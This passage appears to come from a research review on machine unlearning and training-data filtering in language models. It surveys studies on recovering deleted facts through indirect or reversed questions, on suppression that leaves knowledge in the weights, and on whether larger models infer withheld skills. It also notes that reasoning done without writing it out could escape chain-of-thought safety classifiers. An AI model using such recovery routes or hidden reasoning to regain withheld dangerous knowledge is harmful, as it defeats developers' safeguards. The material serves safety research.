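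Counting the supporting facts usually lowered the score by at least 20 percent compared with looking at the target alone, and by over 30 percent in more than half of the settings. When Qwen unlearned with one version of NPO, for example, the score fell from 0.389 to 0.244. Some of the larger percentages are less impressive because the methods had barely worked even on the target alone. One 82 percent drop, for instance, was from 0.122 to 0.022.

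The methods that removed most of the support for the deleted facts also tended to damage the model's knowledge of nearby facts. One scored 0.904 on Llama even with the supporting facts counted, but the model then gave the same answers as before to only 17.5 percent of questions about nearby facts that had no role in the inference.

The rating also makes inference look easier than it would be for a user. In one case, unlearning had apparently removed the fact that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model's remaining knowledge included two related facts, that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge accepted these as support for the missing fact, but it had been told which fact to look for. A user who didn't know the answer would have less reason to pick out these two facts and connect them.

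### Asking the unlearned model indirectly

Other researchers have put indirect questions to the unlearned model itself. In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) had models unlearn single facts, such as who runs Tesla, and then asked questions that depend on those facts, such as where Tesla's chief executive was born. They checked whether the model ranked the correct answer first.

NPO alone made both models collapse, so the researchers combined it with further training on facts the models should keep. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 99.2 to 66.8 percent on the removed facts, but only from 98.1 to 90.0 percent on the indirect questions. In Phi-3.5-Mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, accuracy on the removed facts fell from 89.1 to 36.6 percent, while accuracy on the indirect questions rose from 81.4 to 88.5 percent.

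Phi's written answers suggest something different. On indirect questions that depended on a removed fact, their overlap with the correct answers fell by about half, from 52.6 to 26.9 percent. But the overlap also fell from 53.8 to 31.9 percent on indirect questions about facts Phi was supposed to keep. So most of the first drop was probably general damage to the model, and estimates of how much indirect knowledge survived depend on the measure used.

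Yang proposed deleting a scientific result from a model to see whether the model could rediscover it. Yang cites Choi and colleagues among studies that found models could often reconstruct a deleted fact by another chain of reasoning. But the experiment by Choi and colleagues doesn't really show this, because the deleted fact was a step toward the answer, and the model could answer correctly without inferring that step.

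For example, one question was which continent a French rugby club's country is in. Before any unlearning, Llama wrongly placed the club in the United Kingdom but still answered "Europe", which is correct. A model that has truly forgotten the country could also answer correctly by guessing another European country. Alternatively, a model that answers correctly after unlearning may never have forgotten the country, and may still use it when a question doesn't ask for it directly.

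Choi and colleagues also tried to block these answers. Their system splits a question into single steps, has the original model answer each step, and declines to reply if the unlearned model assigns a low probability to any of those answers. On Llama, this cut accuracy on the indirect questions to about 7 percent, but it also lowered accuracy on indirect questions about retained facts from 95.4 to 86.2 percent. Like Maccoby and Wang's method, the system leaves the knowledge in the weights.

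#### Turning the question around

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) added questions that reverse the removed fact. For example, if a model has to forget a country's capital, it is asked which country that city is the capital of. The paper scored forgetting from 0 to 1, with higher scores for replies that overlapped less with the right answer.

Gradient ascent almost completely stopped Mistral 7B from answering direct questions but did not reduce its ability to answer reversed ones. Its score, where higher means more forgetting, rose from 0.253 to 0.985 on direct questions and fell slightly from 0.364 to 0.322 on reversed questions.

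Unlearning can leave the reverse of the target fact intact. By Wu and colleagues' definition, the reverse is a supporting fact one step away from the target, which makes it the easiest way to derive the target.

Results were mixed for two- and three-hop questions. After unlearning with NPO, Llama 3 8B forgot the answers to these questions less thoroughly than the answers to direct questions (0.406 against 0.635), while Mistral forgot both almost completely.

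#### Six forms of inference

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, a benchmark from August 2026, covers more kinds of indirect question. The researchers tested six unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B and on two sizes of Qwen3, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They built the questions from an existing set of facts about the real world and from the Harry Potter books. Their measure allows for some questions being harder than others from the start:

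forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

If accuracy falls from 80 to 20 percent, forget quality is 75 percent. It is negative if the model gets better at the questions after unlearning.

The table gives forget quality for Llama, in percent. RMU is a form of representation misdirection. PALU evens out the probabilities of the most likely words at the points where a sensitive answer begins. Attention shifting (AS) reduces the model's attention to important words in the text it should forget.

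| Form of question | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | RMU | PALU | AS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72.0 | 71.9 | 59.0 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 5.8 |
| Chain of facts | 82.8 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 33.0 | 11.3 | −16.3 |
| General rule applied to a case | 76.7 | 63.0 | 52.7 | 6.8 | −26.0 | −54.8 |
| Another name for the same thing | 69.1 | 59.9 | 39.8 | 81.6 | 76.0 | 61.5 |
| Property that two things share | 74.7 | 44.3 | 69.4 | 87.9 | 80.6 | 72.5 |
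| Elimination of the alternatives | 33.3 | 31.4 | 34.9 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 71.0 |
| Reasoning back from a false consequence | 88.6 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 10.6 | 14.6 | −43.9 |

After gradient ascent, Llama still did fairly well at elimination but had lost most of its ability to reason back from a false consequence. After RMU, the pattern was reversed. A developer who tested only one form of inference could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate how well a method had worked.

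Indirect questions didn't always recover more unlearned knowledge than direct ones, either. Across all three models, forget quality was lower for the indirect question in 62 of 108 comparisons. For chains of facts, which most other benchmarks use, it was lower in 10 of 18. If indirect questions reliably got around unlearning, we would expect both counts to be much higher.

Some of the variation probably comes from the questions themselves. In one example of reasoning back from a false consequence, the premises are that any student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that someone won't learn it. A model can conclude that this person isn't his student without remembering anything about Dumbledore. Elimination questions also narrow the possible answers by naming the ones to rule out. There is no obvious reason why unlearning a fact would affect logic that a model can do entirely from the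 prompt.

The negative scores are also hard to explain as recomposition, since removing a fact shouldn't give a model more to reason from. Unlearning may have changed how the model phrases its answers, or made it more willing to guess. The researchers also often recovered removed knowledge without supplying new information, which suggests that unlearning had suppressed much of it.

### Choosing which supporting facts to remove

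If a model has to lose some supporting facts, a developer will want to remove those whose loss does the least harm. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, treat this choice as a minimum-cut problem, a standard network problem of finding the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal disconnects one point from another.

To find a route from the subject of the target fact to its object, they first ask the model what it knows about the subject, then about the people and things it mentions, and so on. They also use the Jacobian lens to read names from the model's internal states that its reply left out. Including these names raised the share of targets with at least one valid route found from 76 to 93 percent in Gemma 4 31B, and from 91 to 96 percent in Qwen3.5 27B. A separate language model then checks whether the facts on each route imply the target.

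The penalty for removing a fact is the model's confidence in it. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Xavier is Wyatt's father, 0.6 that Camila is married to Xavier, 0.8 that Zoe is Wyatt's sister and 0.7 that Camila is Zoe's mother. Removing the second and fourth facts breaks both routes to the conclusion that Camila is Wyatt's mother, with the lowest total penalty, 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. This keeps the facts the model is most confident in, but confidence is a crude measure of a fact's importance, because a model could be unsure of a fact on which a lot of other knowledge depends.

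Wang and colleagues tested the method on facts from the Harry Potter books. For each model, they chose the 100 targets with the most supporting routes. They compared unlearning the targets alone, the targets with the minimum cut, and the targets with every supporting fact they had found. Their main score looks at each route separately. A route scores 1 if the model now gets any of its facts wrong or answers "Unknown". Otherwise, it scores

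1 − (confidence after ÷ confidence before)

where the confidence of a route is that of its weakest fact. They average this over the routes for each target, and then over the targets. The table shows the results for gradient ascent, in percent.

| Model | What it had to unlearn | Facts | Routes broken or weakened | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets only | 100 | 79.9 | 88.5 | 89.4 |
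| | Targets and minimum cut | 236 | 92.6 | 74.5 | 88.6 |
| | Targets and all support | 616 | 96.3 | 70.7 | 87.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 100 | 55.2 | 88.8 | 74.0 |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 232 | 69.0 | 90.5 | 69.8 |
| | Targets and all support | 639 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Removing the minimum cut scored higher than removing only the targets, with all five unlearning methods and on both models. On Qwen, the score rose by 0.10 to 0.33 out of 1.

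Part of that gain came from unlearning more facts. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the targets-only set to 236 examples as well, the minimum cut's advantage on Qwen shrank to between 0.03 and 0.17. The cut also damaged nearby facts more in all of these comparisons. So choosing the right facts helps, but less than the main results suggest.

Removing all the support, with either gradient ascent or NPO, reduced Gemma's score on the reasoning test to zero, and none of its answers about nearby facts stayed the same. But its MMLU score fell only from 76 percent to about 74. The MMLU test compared the probabilities of given options, while the reasoning test required the model to write out its working, so the model may have lost the ability to produce a usable answer more than the knowledge itself.

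That also makes the perfect score for breaking routes less impressive. The score counts a wrong answer or "Unknown" as success, so a model too broken to answer any question would also score perfectly. Scores for forgetting mean little unless someone checks that the model can still answer other questions in the same format.

The method also worked less well as the number of targets grew. Averaged over the five unlearning methods on Qwen, the score was 0.99 with 50 targets, 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. The researchers added targets in order of how many supporting routes they had, so the average number of routes per target changed along with the number of targets. Wang and colleagues suggest their search may have missed more of the routes to the later targets. Removing 200 facts drawn from a set of novels is a very small task compared with removing the specialised knowledge in a scientific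 field.

Ordinary unlearning sometimes weakens supporting facts too. Unlearning only the 100 targets with gradient ascent already gave Qwen a score of 0.80, probably because many of the targets supported one another. They were among the best-connected facts in the books. But when the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, unlearning the targets alone gave a negative score with three of the five methods, meaning the model had become more confident of some of the supporting facts.

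### Telling recomposition from suppression

These studies don't quite test whether unlearned models deduce the facts they have lost. Wu and colleagues used a program to make the deductions, and Wei and colleagues used o4-mini to judge them. Wang and colleagues' score measures whether a model still knows the supporting facts, but a model could know all of them and never connect them.

Choi and colleagues and the Leak-Resistant paper both questioned the unlearned models themselves. But the models may have answered correctly by using shortcuts or suppressed copies of the removed facts, rather than by inference.

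*ShadowBench* (2026) made models unlearn people and then asked about them indirectly. For famous people, the models often wrote the supposedly forgotten name in their reasoning and used it to reach the answer. For obscure people, the name never appeared, but the models still answered 60 to 90 percent of the indirect questions correctly.

The researchers describe the famous cases as reconstruction, but unlearning could equally have suppressed the name without removing it from the weights, since the model produces it so readily. In the obscure cases, the model may have linked one detail about the person directly to another, without going through the name. That link would survive any unlearning that concentrated on the name.

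Theory also gives some reason to suspect suppression. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), not to be confused with the similarly titled paper by Wei and colleagues, separates the part of a network that builds internal representations from the part that turns them into words. Changing the second part can hide almost all sign of a fact in the output while the representations still contain a good deal of information about it. A model's failure to state a fact is therefore weak evidence that the fact has been removed, though this result doesn't show how often such hiding happens in practice.

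The best control is a model that never learned the removed fact. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that researchers should judge unlearning in general against a model retrained without the unwanted data, comparing internal representations as well as answers. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) makes comparisons of this kind and finds that common methods don't come very close to matching the retrained model. On a standard set of facts about invented authors, next-word probabilities after gradient ascent and NPO diverged from the retrained model's by 0.7 to 1.2 on a standard measure, compared with about 0.1 for methods designed to restore the model's original behaviour.

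To isolate recomposition, researchers would need two comparison models, one trained on the supporting facts but never on the target, and the other trained on neither. They would ask both models and the unlearned model the same questions about the target.

Suppose the unlearned model gets 50 percent right, the model with only the supporting facts gets 30 percent, and the model with neither the supporting facts nor the deleted ones gets 10 percent. Guessing would account for about 10 points and recomposition for another 20, and the last 20 would most likely be suppressed knowledge. These estimates are rough, because unlearning may also damage a model's ability to use the supporting facts. But if the model with the supporting facts did no better than the model without them, there would be little reason to think the unlearned model was inferring anything.

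Wu and colleagues' invented families would suit this test well. Their models learned the family facts only through fine-tuning, so leaving out Camila's child would take one more training run on a fairly small model. Researchers should run the test with and without written reasoning, since fine-tuned models may be able to combine invented facts only when they write out their reasoning. A test on real facts would be more informative about deletion in practice, but it would require pretraining a model from scratch without the target fact.

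## Is withheld knowledge better protected in larger models?

People disagree about whether larger models will infer more of what data filtering withholds. Those who expect filtering to weaken over time think they will, while those who expect it to last think a larger model will lack the withheld knowledge just as much as a smaller one.

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree, but they mostly measure different things and are probably both right. One found that filtering gets more effective as models grow, and the other found that general progress makes up for withheld data.

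### Medicine withheld at several sizes

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford filtered medical content out of the training data for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored around chance on medical exams, but the smaller ones were too weak for these exams even without filtering. The scores therefore can't show how the effect of filtering changes with model size, so they also measured how well each model predicted the text of medical articles.

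They expressed the result as an effective compute slowdown. Suppose a filtered model takes an amount of computation C_f to train and reaches a certain prediction error on medical text. From a series of unfiltered models, the researchers estimated C_u, the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error. Then

slowdown = C_f ÷ C_u

The slowdown grew with model size under both kinds of filtering. For the largest models, it was about 30-fold when the filter removed whole documents and about 7,000-fold when it replaced individual medical words with a placeholder.

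These figures can be converted into model sizes because Rathi and Radford gave each model text in proportion to its number of parameters, so computation grew with roughly the square of model size. On that basis, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. With token filtering, it did about as well as one with roughly 20 million. The smallest model in the series was three times that size, so the figure of 7,000 probably depends on extending the trend line beyond the measurements.

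Prediction error can also overstate a model's ignorance. A token-filtered model is never trained to produce medical words, so it may give them a low probability even where it could infer what should come next. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the measure favours token filtering, which is one reason they also gave their largest models exams and open questions.

In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering could also worsen prediction of medical text as much as document filtering did, while harming prediction of biology text less.

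Even a large slowdown only delays learning. The filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. If a developer's training computation grew tenfold every two years, a 30-fold slowdown would put its filtered models about three years behind, and a 7,000-fold slowdown nearly eight. The delay would be longer if the slowdown kept growing. But a developer worried about a fixed level of dangerous skill needs to know when a filtered model will reach that level, which can't be determined from the gap to an unfiltered model.

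### Why the gap widens

Roland and colleagues found the same trend when they withheld cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp from models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, while a larger model has to get more of its improvement from text about the subject.

If they are right, the gap widens mainly because the unfiltered model improves faster, even if the filtered model gets no worse. They offer this as speculation, and at the two largest sizes they trained each version only once.

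Maiwald and colleagues measured how much filtering training data reduces the benefit of scale. They trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without one broad group of proteins, then tested the models' predictions about that group and other proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones on the withheld group and 99 percent as much on other proteins. Later training on the withheld data reversed the effect.

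The 36 percent is probably the most direct estimate of how much general progress helps with a withheld subject. It is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 60 percent, because there were only 31 tests for the withheld domain and one training run per model. The models also predict properties of proteins and don't reason in language, and they may have applied general patterns to unfamiliar cases without inferring any particular missing fact. Still, scale helped the filtered models with material they had never seen, though much less than it helped the unfiltered ones.

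The trend is less clear in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which also withheld medicine. It focuses on a training method that works on top of filtering, but it also includes models trained with filtering alone. The table shows how much worse these models were than unfiltered ones of the same size at predicting the correct answers to medical questions. A higher number means a wider gap.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering |
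|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 3.04 |

The gap widened with token filtering but not with document filtering. At the largest model size, though, the researchers also raised the share of tokens they filtered from 15 to 20 percent, which may explain much of the last increase in the gap.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the growing slowdown that Rathi and Radford found. Each further reduction in prediction error takes more computation than the last, so a constant gap in error can mean a growing gap in computation. Whether filtering gets stronger with scale therefore depends partly on whether its effect is measured in error or in computation.

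### What a chess model learned about check without being taught

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, asked how much of a withheld skill a model learns from the rest of its training data. They withheld single skills from models of chess, the board game Othello, text descriptions of molecules, nested brackets and ordinary web text.

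In most of their experiments, the model could still read examples of the skill but got no training signal from them. For instance, a chess player whose king is under attack, or in check, must make a move that ends the attack. The model read games containing such moves, but the researchers never trained it to predict those moves.

A chess model with 64 million parameters, trained this way, hadn't learned that check restricts which moves are legal. When the king was in check, it put 48 percent of its probability on moves that would have been legal if not for the check. A fully trained model put 2 percent on such moves.

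But the untaught model was good at choosing among the legal replies. When there were at least two legal replies, the one it ranked highest among them matched the human player's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the fully trained model and 30 percent by chance.

That model's training data included replies to check, so Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games without checks. They tested these models on the first check in other games. The models ranked the player's actual reply first among the legal ones in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for fully trained models.

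A stricter test used pairs of positions with the same two moves available, where one move was legal in the first position and the other in the second, so a model couldn't succeed by always favoring the same move. Among models trained without any examples of check, those with 9.7 million parameters preferred the legal move in both positions in 65 percent of pairs, and those with 163 million did so in 78 percent. Fully trained models did so in 93 to 97 percent.

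This is good evidence of recomposition during training. Even in games without a check, players keep their kings off attacked squares, and the models seem to have inferred from this much of what they needed to escape an attack they had never seen. The larger model also did this better, which fits the prediction that removal becomes less effective as models grow, although there was only one model of each size.

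However, the ranking results make the models look more capable than they are. Software that knew the rules first discarded every illegal move, so it applied the rule about check that the researchers had withheld from the models. Someone who took the untaught model's first suggestion would often get an illegal move. A model's inferences may be of little use to a person who can't tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

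Learning part of the skill didn't teach the model the rest either. The researchers later trained one of the small models on replies to checks by a knight, which a player can't block by putting a piece in the way. This raised the probability of a legal move from 57 to 90 percent in other knight checks. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell slightly, from 39 to 35 percent.

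Other skills were much harder to infer. In the notation for molecules, the same digit marks the atoms where a ring opens and closes. A model with no training signal for closing digits gave the correct one a probability of 0.04 percent and tended to write another atom instead. When the researchers restored the signal, the probability reached 36 percent after two training updates. The model had probably tracked open rings all along and only needed to learn to write the closing digit. Before those updates, a test of the model's answers would have made the skill look almost absent.

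The largest experiment that withheld a whole subject used the programming language Rust and a 7-billion-parameter model. A filter removed 97 percent of the Rust text from the training data. When asked to write short Rust functions, the filtered model produced code that compiled 18 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for an unfiltered model. The filtered model may have learned to do this from the remaining Rust text or from other programming languages, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

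### Corpus support and the odds formula

Marosi and Antal also give a formula for how much the rest of the training data contributes to a skill. It uses odds, the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. In chess, a right answer is a legal escape from check, and a wrong one leaves the king under attack.

Let f be the fraction of the skill's examples that the model is trained to predict, and L its prediction error on everything else, which serves as a measure of general progress. At any one position, the formula is

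odds(L, f) = f × odds(L, 1) + (1 − f) × odds(L, 0)

A model trained on a tenth of the examples should therefore have odds a tenth of the way from an untaught model's to a fully taught model's, if all three have made the same general progress.

Corpus support, written τ, expresses the contribution of the rest of the data in units of what the skill's own examples add:

τ = odds(L, 0) ÷ [odds(L, 1) − odds(L, 0)]

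Suppose that in some position a fully taught model's odds of a legal escape are 23 to 1, and an untaught model's are 3 to 1. Corpus support is 3 ÷ (23 − 3) = 0.15, so the rest of the data contributes as much as 15 percent of the skill's own examples. A model taught a tenth of the examples should have odds of 0.1 × 23 + 0.9 × 3 = 5 to 1. These are probabilities of about 96 percent for the fully taught model, 75 percent for the untaught one and 83 percent for the one taught a tenth.

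Using only measurements from fully taught and untaught models, the formula closely predicted the results for check in 15 small chess models trained on different fractions of the examples. It also did fairly well for country capitals in 7-billion-parameter models. Without extra fitted parameters, it was considerably off for several other skills, so it is safer to treat it as a good description of two skills than as a general law.

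As the chess models improved, corpus support for replying to check fell from about 0.15 to about 0.014. By the formula, an untaught model's odds fell from about 13 percent of a fully taught model's to about 1.4 percent. Among models at the same level of general progress, corpus support showed no trend with size. Larger models matter here because they usually get further in training.

The untaught models improved even as corpus support fell. Their overall odds of a legal escape rose by half over this period, while those of the fully taught models rose fivefold. These odds pool thousands of positions, which makes the change look smaller than it does in the formula for a single position. As the models improved, they learned slightly more about escaping check from the rest of the data, but far more from the skill's own examples. Roland and colleagues explain the widening gap the same way.

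Corpus support also depended on what else the developer left in. In many positions without a check, a player must still avoid exposing the king by moving another piece. When Marosi and Antal removed the training signal for these related positions too, corpus support fell by 63 percent. Removing the signal for random groups of positions lowered it by only 19 or 33 percent. This supports the idea that a broad filter works partly by removing the supporting facts.

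Withholding the training signal for selected moves is more artificial than removing documents. But removing whole games that contained a check delayed the skill 78 to 87 percent as much as withholding the signal did, so the results probably carry over reasonably well to ordinary filtering.

#### What a leak does to the gap

The formula also suggests that the gap keeps widening only if the filter is nearly complete. If a filter misses 3 percent of the examples of a skill, the filtered model's odds can't fall below 3 percent of the unfiltered model's, however small corpus support becomes, so the gap should widen for a while and then level off.

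The chess models followed this pattern. Over most of the same stretch of progress, the ratio of a fully taught model's odds to an untaught model's grew about fourfold, while the same ratio for models that had kept 30 percent of the examples grew by only about a quarter.

Rathi and Radford also deliberately gave some tokens the wrong label, and found that even a small increase in the filter's error rate made filtering much less effective. Setting the filter to remove far more text could partly compensate in larger models, which still learned the subjects they were meant to retain, though not quite as well.

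### A wider gap and faster learning

Marosi and Antal also gave models the withheld examples later and measured how much data the models needed to reach a fixed level of skill. In one experiment, they withheld country capitals from two 7-billion-parameter models and saved each model at several points in training. At an intermediate point, the models needed 15 and 22 percent of the data that an ordinary model needs from scratch. By the end of training, they needed 1.8 and 1.1 percent.

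When the researchers assigned the capitals to the wrong countries, one of the final versions needed 12 times as much data to learn the false pairs as the true ones. The rest of its training text had evidently prepared it for the true ones, so these models weren't simply faster at learning anything new.

So as a model improves, it can fall further behind an unfiltered model on the withheld skill yet learn that skill more quickly. Similarly, a violinist who has never touched a cello falls further behind a cellist every year, but as she practices the violin, she would need fewer cello lessons to play a simple piece. Marosi and Antal argue that their results explain both trends in Rathi and Radford's study, where larger filtered models fell further behind but needed a smaller share of their original training data to catch up.

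The evidence that larger models learn withheld knowledge more easily later is more mixed than the evidence for a widening gap. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, about 30 times as much for the largest as for the smallest, so a smaller share could still be a larger amount. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the amount of medical text needed to catch up fell by about a quarter as document-filtered models grew, but rose for token-filtered ones. Maiwald and colleagues trained all their protein models on the same amount of data and found that larger ones needed more to catch up.

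Much of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of target. Marosi and Antal used a fixed level of skill. The other three studies used the performance of an unfiltered model of the same size, which rises as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues' larger models learned faster, but they had a larger gap to close. A fixed level of skill seems more relevant to a developer worried about misuse, because the skill a task requires doesn't depend on how well an unfiltered model could do it.

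Only the gap is evidence about recomposition, because it shows what a filtered model can do with what remains in its training data. The results on later learning show what happens once someone supplies the missing material. But faster learning can weaken a filter even if nobody tampers with the model. If a better model needs fewer examples to learn a skill, it will learn more from the same few documents that the filter missed.

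Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in sufficiently capable models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses or from a handful that a search tool puts in the prompt. In either case, filtering would fail without the model inferring anything from harmless facts.

### Models larger than 7 billion parameters

None of these studies tests a frontier model trained to reason. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the researchers mostly scored next-token predictions or short answers. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether their trend continues at frontier scale or survives the further training developers give a model before release. Glarou and Jaggi say their results don't establish trends for larger models or for hazardous subjects.

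The missing sizes matter because latent multi-hop accuracy has risen sharply in models far larger than any in these studies. The models studied may have been unable to combine many useful facts in a forward pass. A larger model could infer more from the same text, and one that reasons at length could infer still more. The gap might then stop widening or begin to close, at least in subjects where the remaining facts imply the missing ones. Repeating Deep Ignorance's single-size experiment with a larger model wouldn't settle this alone, since identifying a trend requires several sizes.

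Filtering a frontier model's training data may also be harder in practice. Rathi and Radford labelled their data with the help of models much more capable than the ones they were training. A developer training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to do the labelling, and the older model that runs the filter might not flag subtle hints that help the new model infer a withheld fact.

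Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful even if the trend reverses, because a model without direct knowledge of a subject would have to reason about it at length in its chain of thought, where a safety classifier could catch it. This is less likely to hold for a model that can do more of the reasoning without writing it out.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether models can learn dangerous capabilities from innocuous training data, how much data that would take, and how the answer changes with scale. The chess results suggest that a model can learn a good deal about some skills this way. The molecular notation results suggest that a model can be very close to learning other skills while still giving almost no correct answers.
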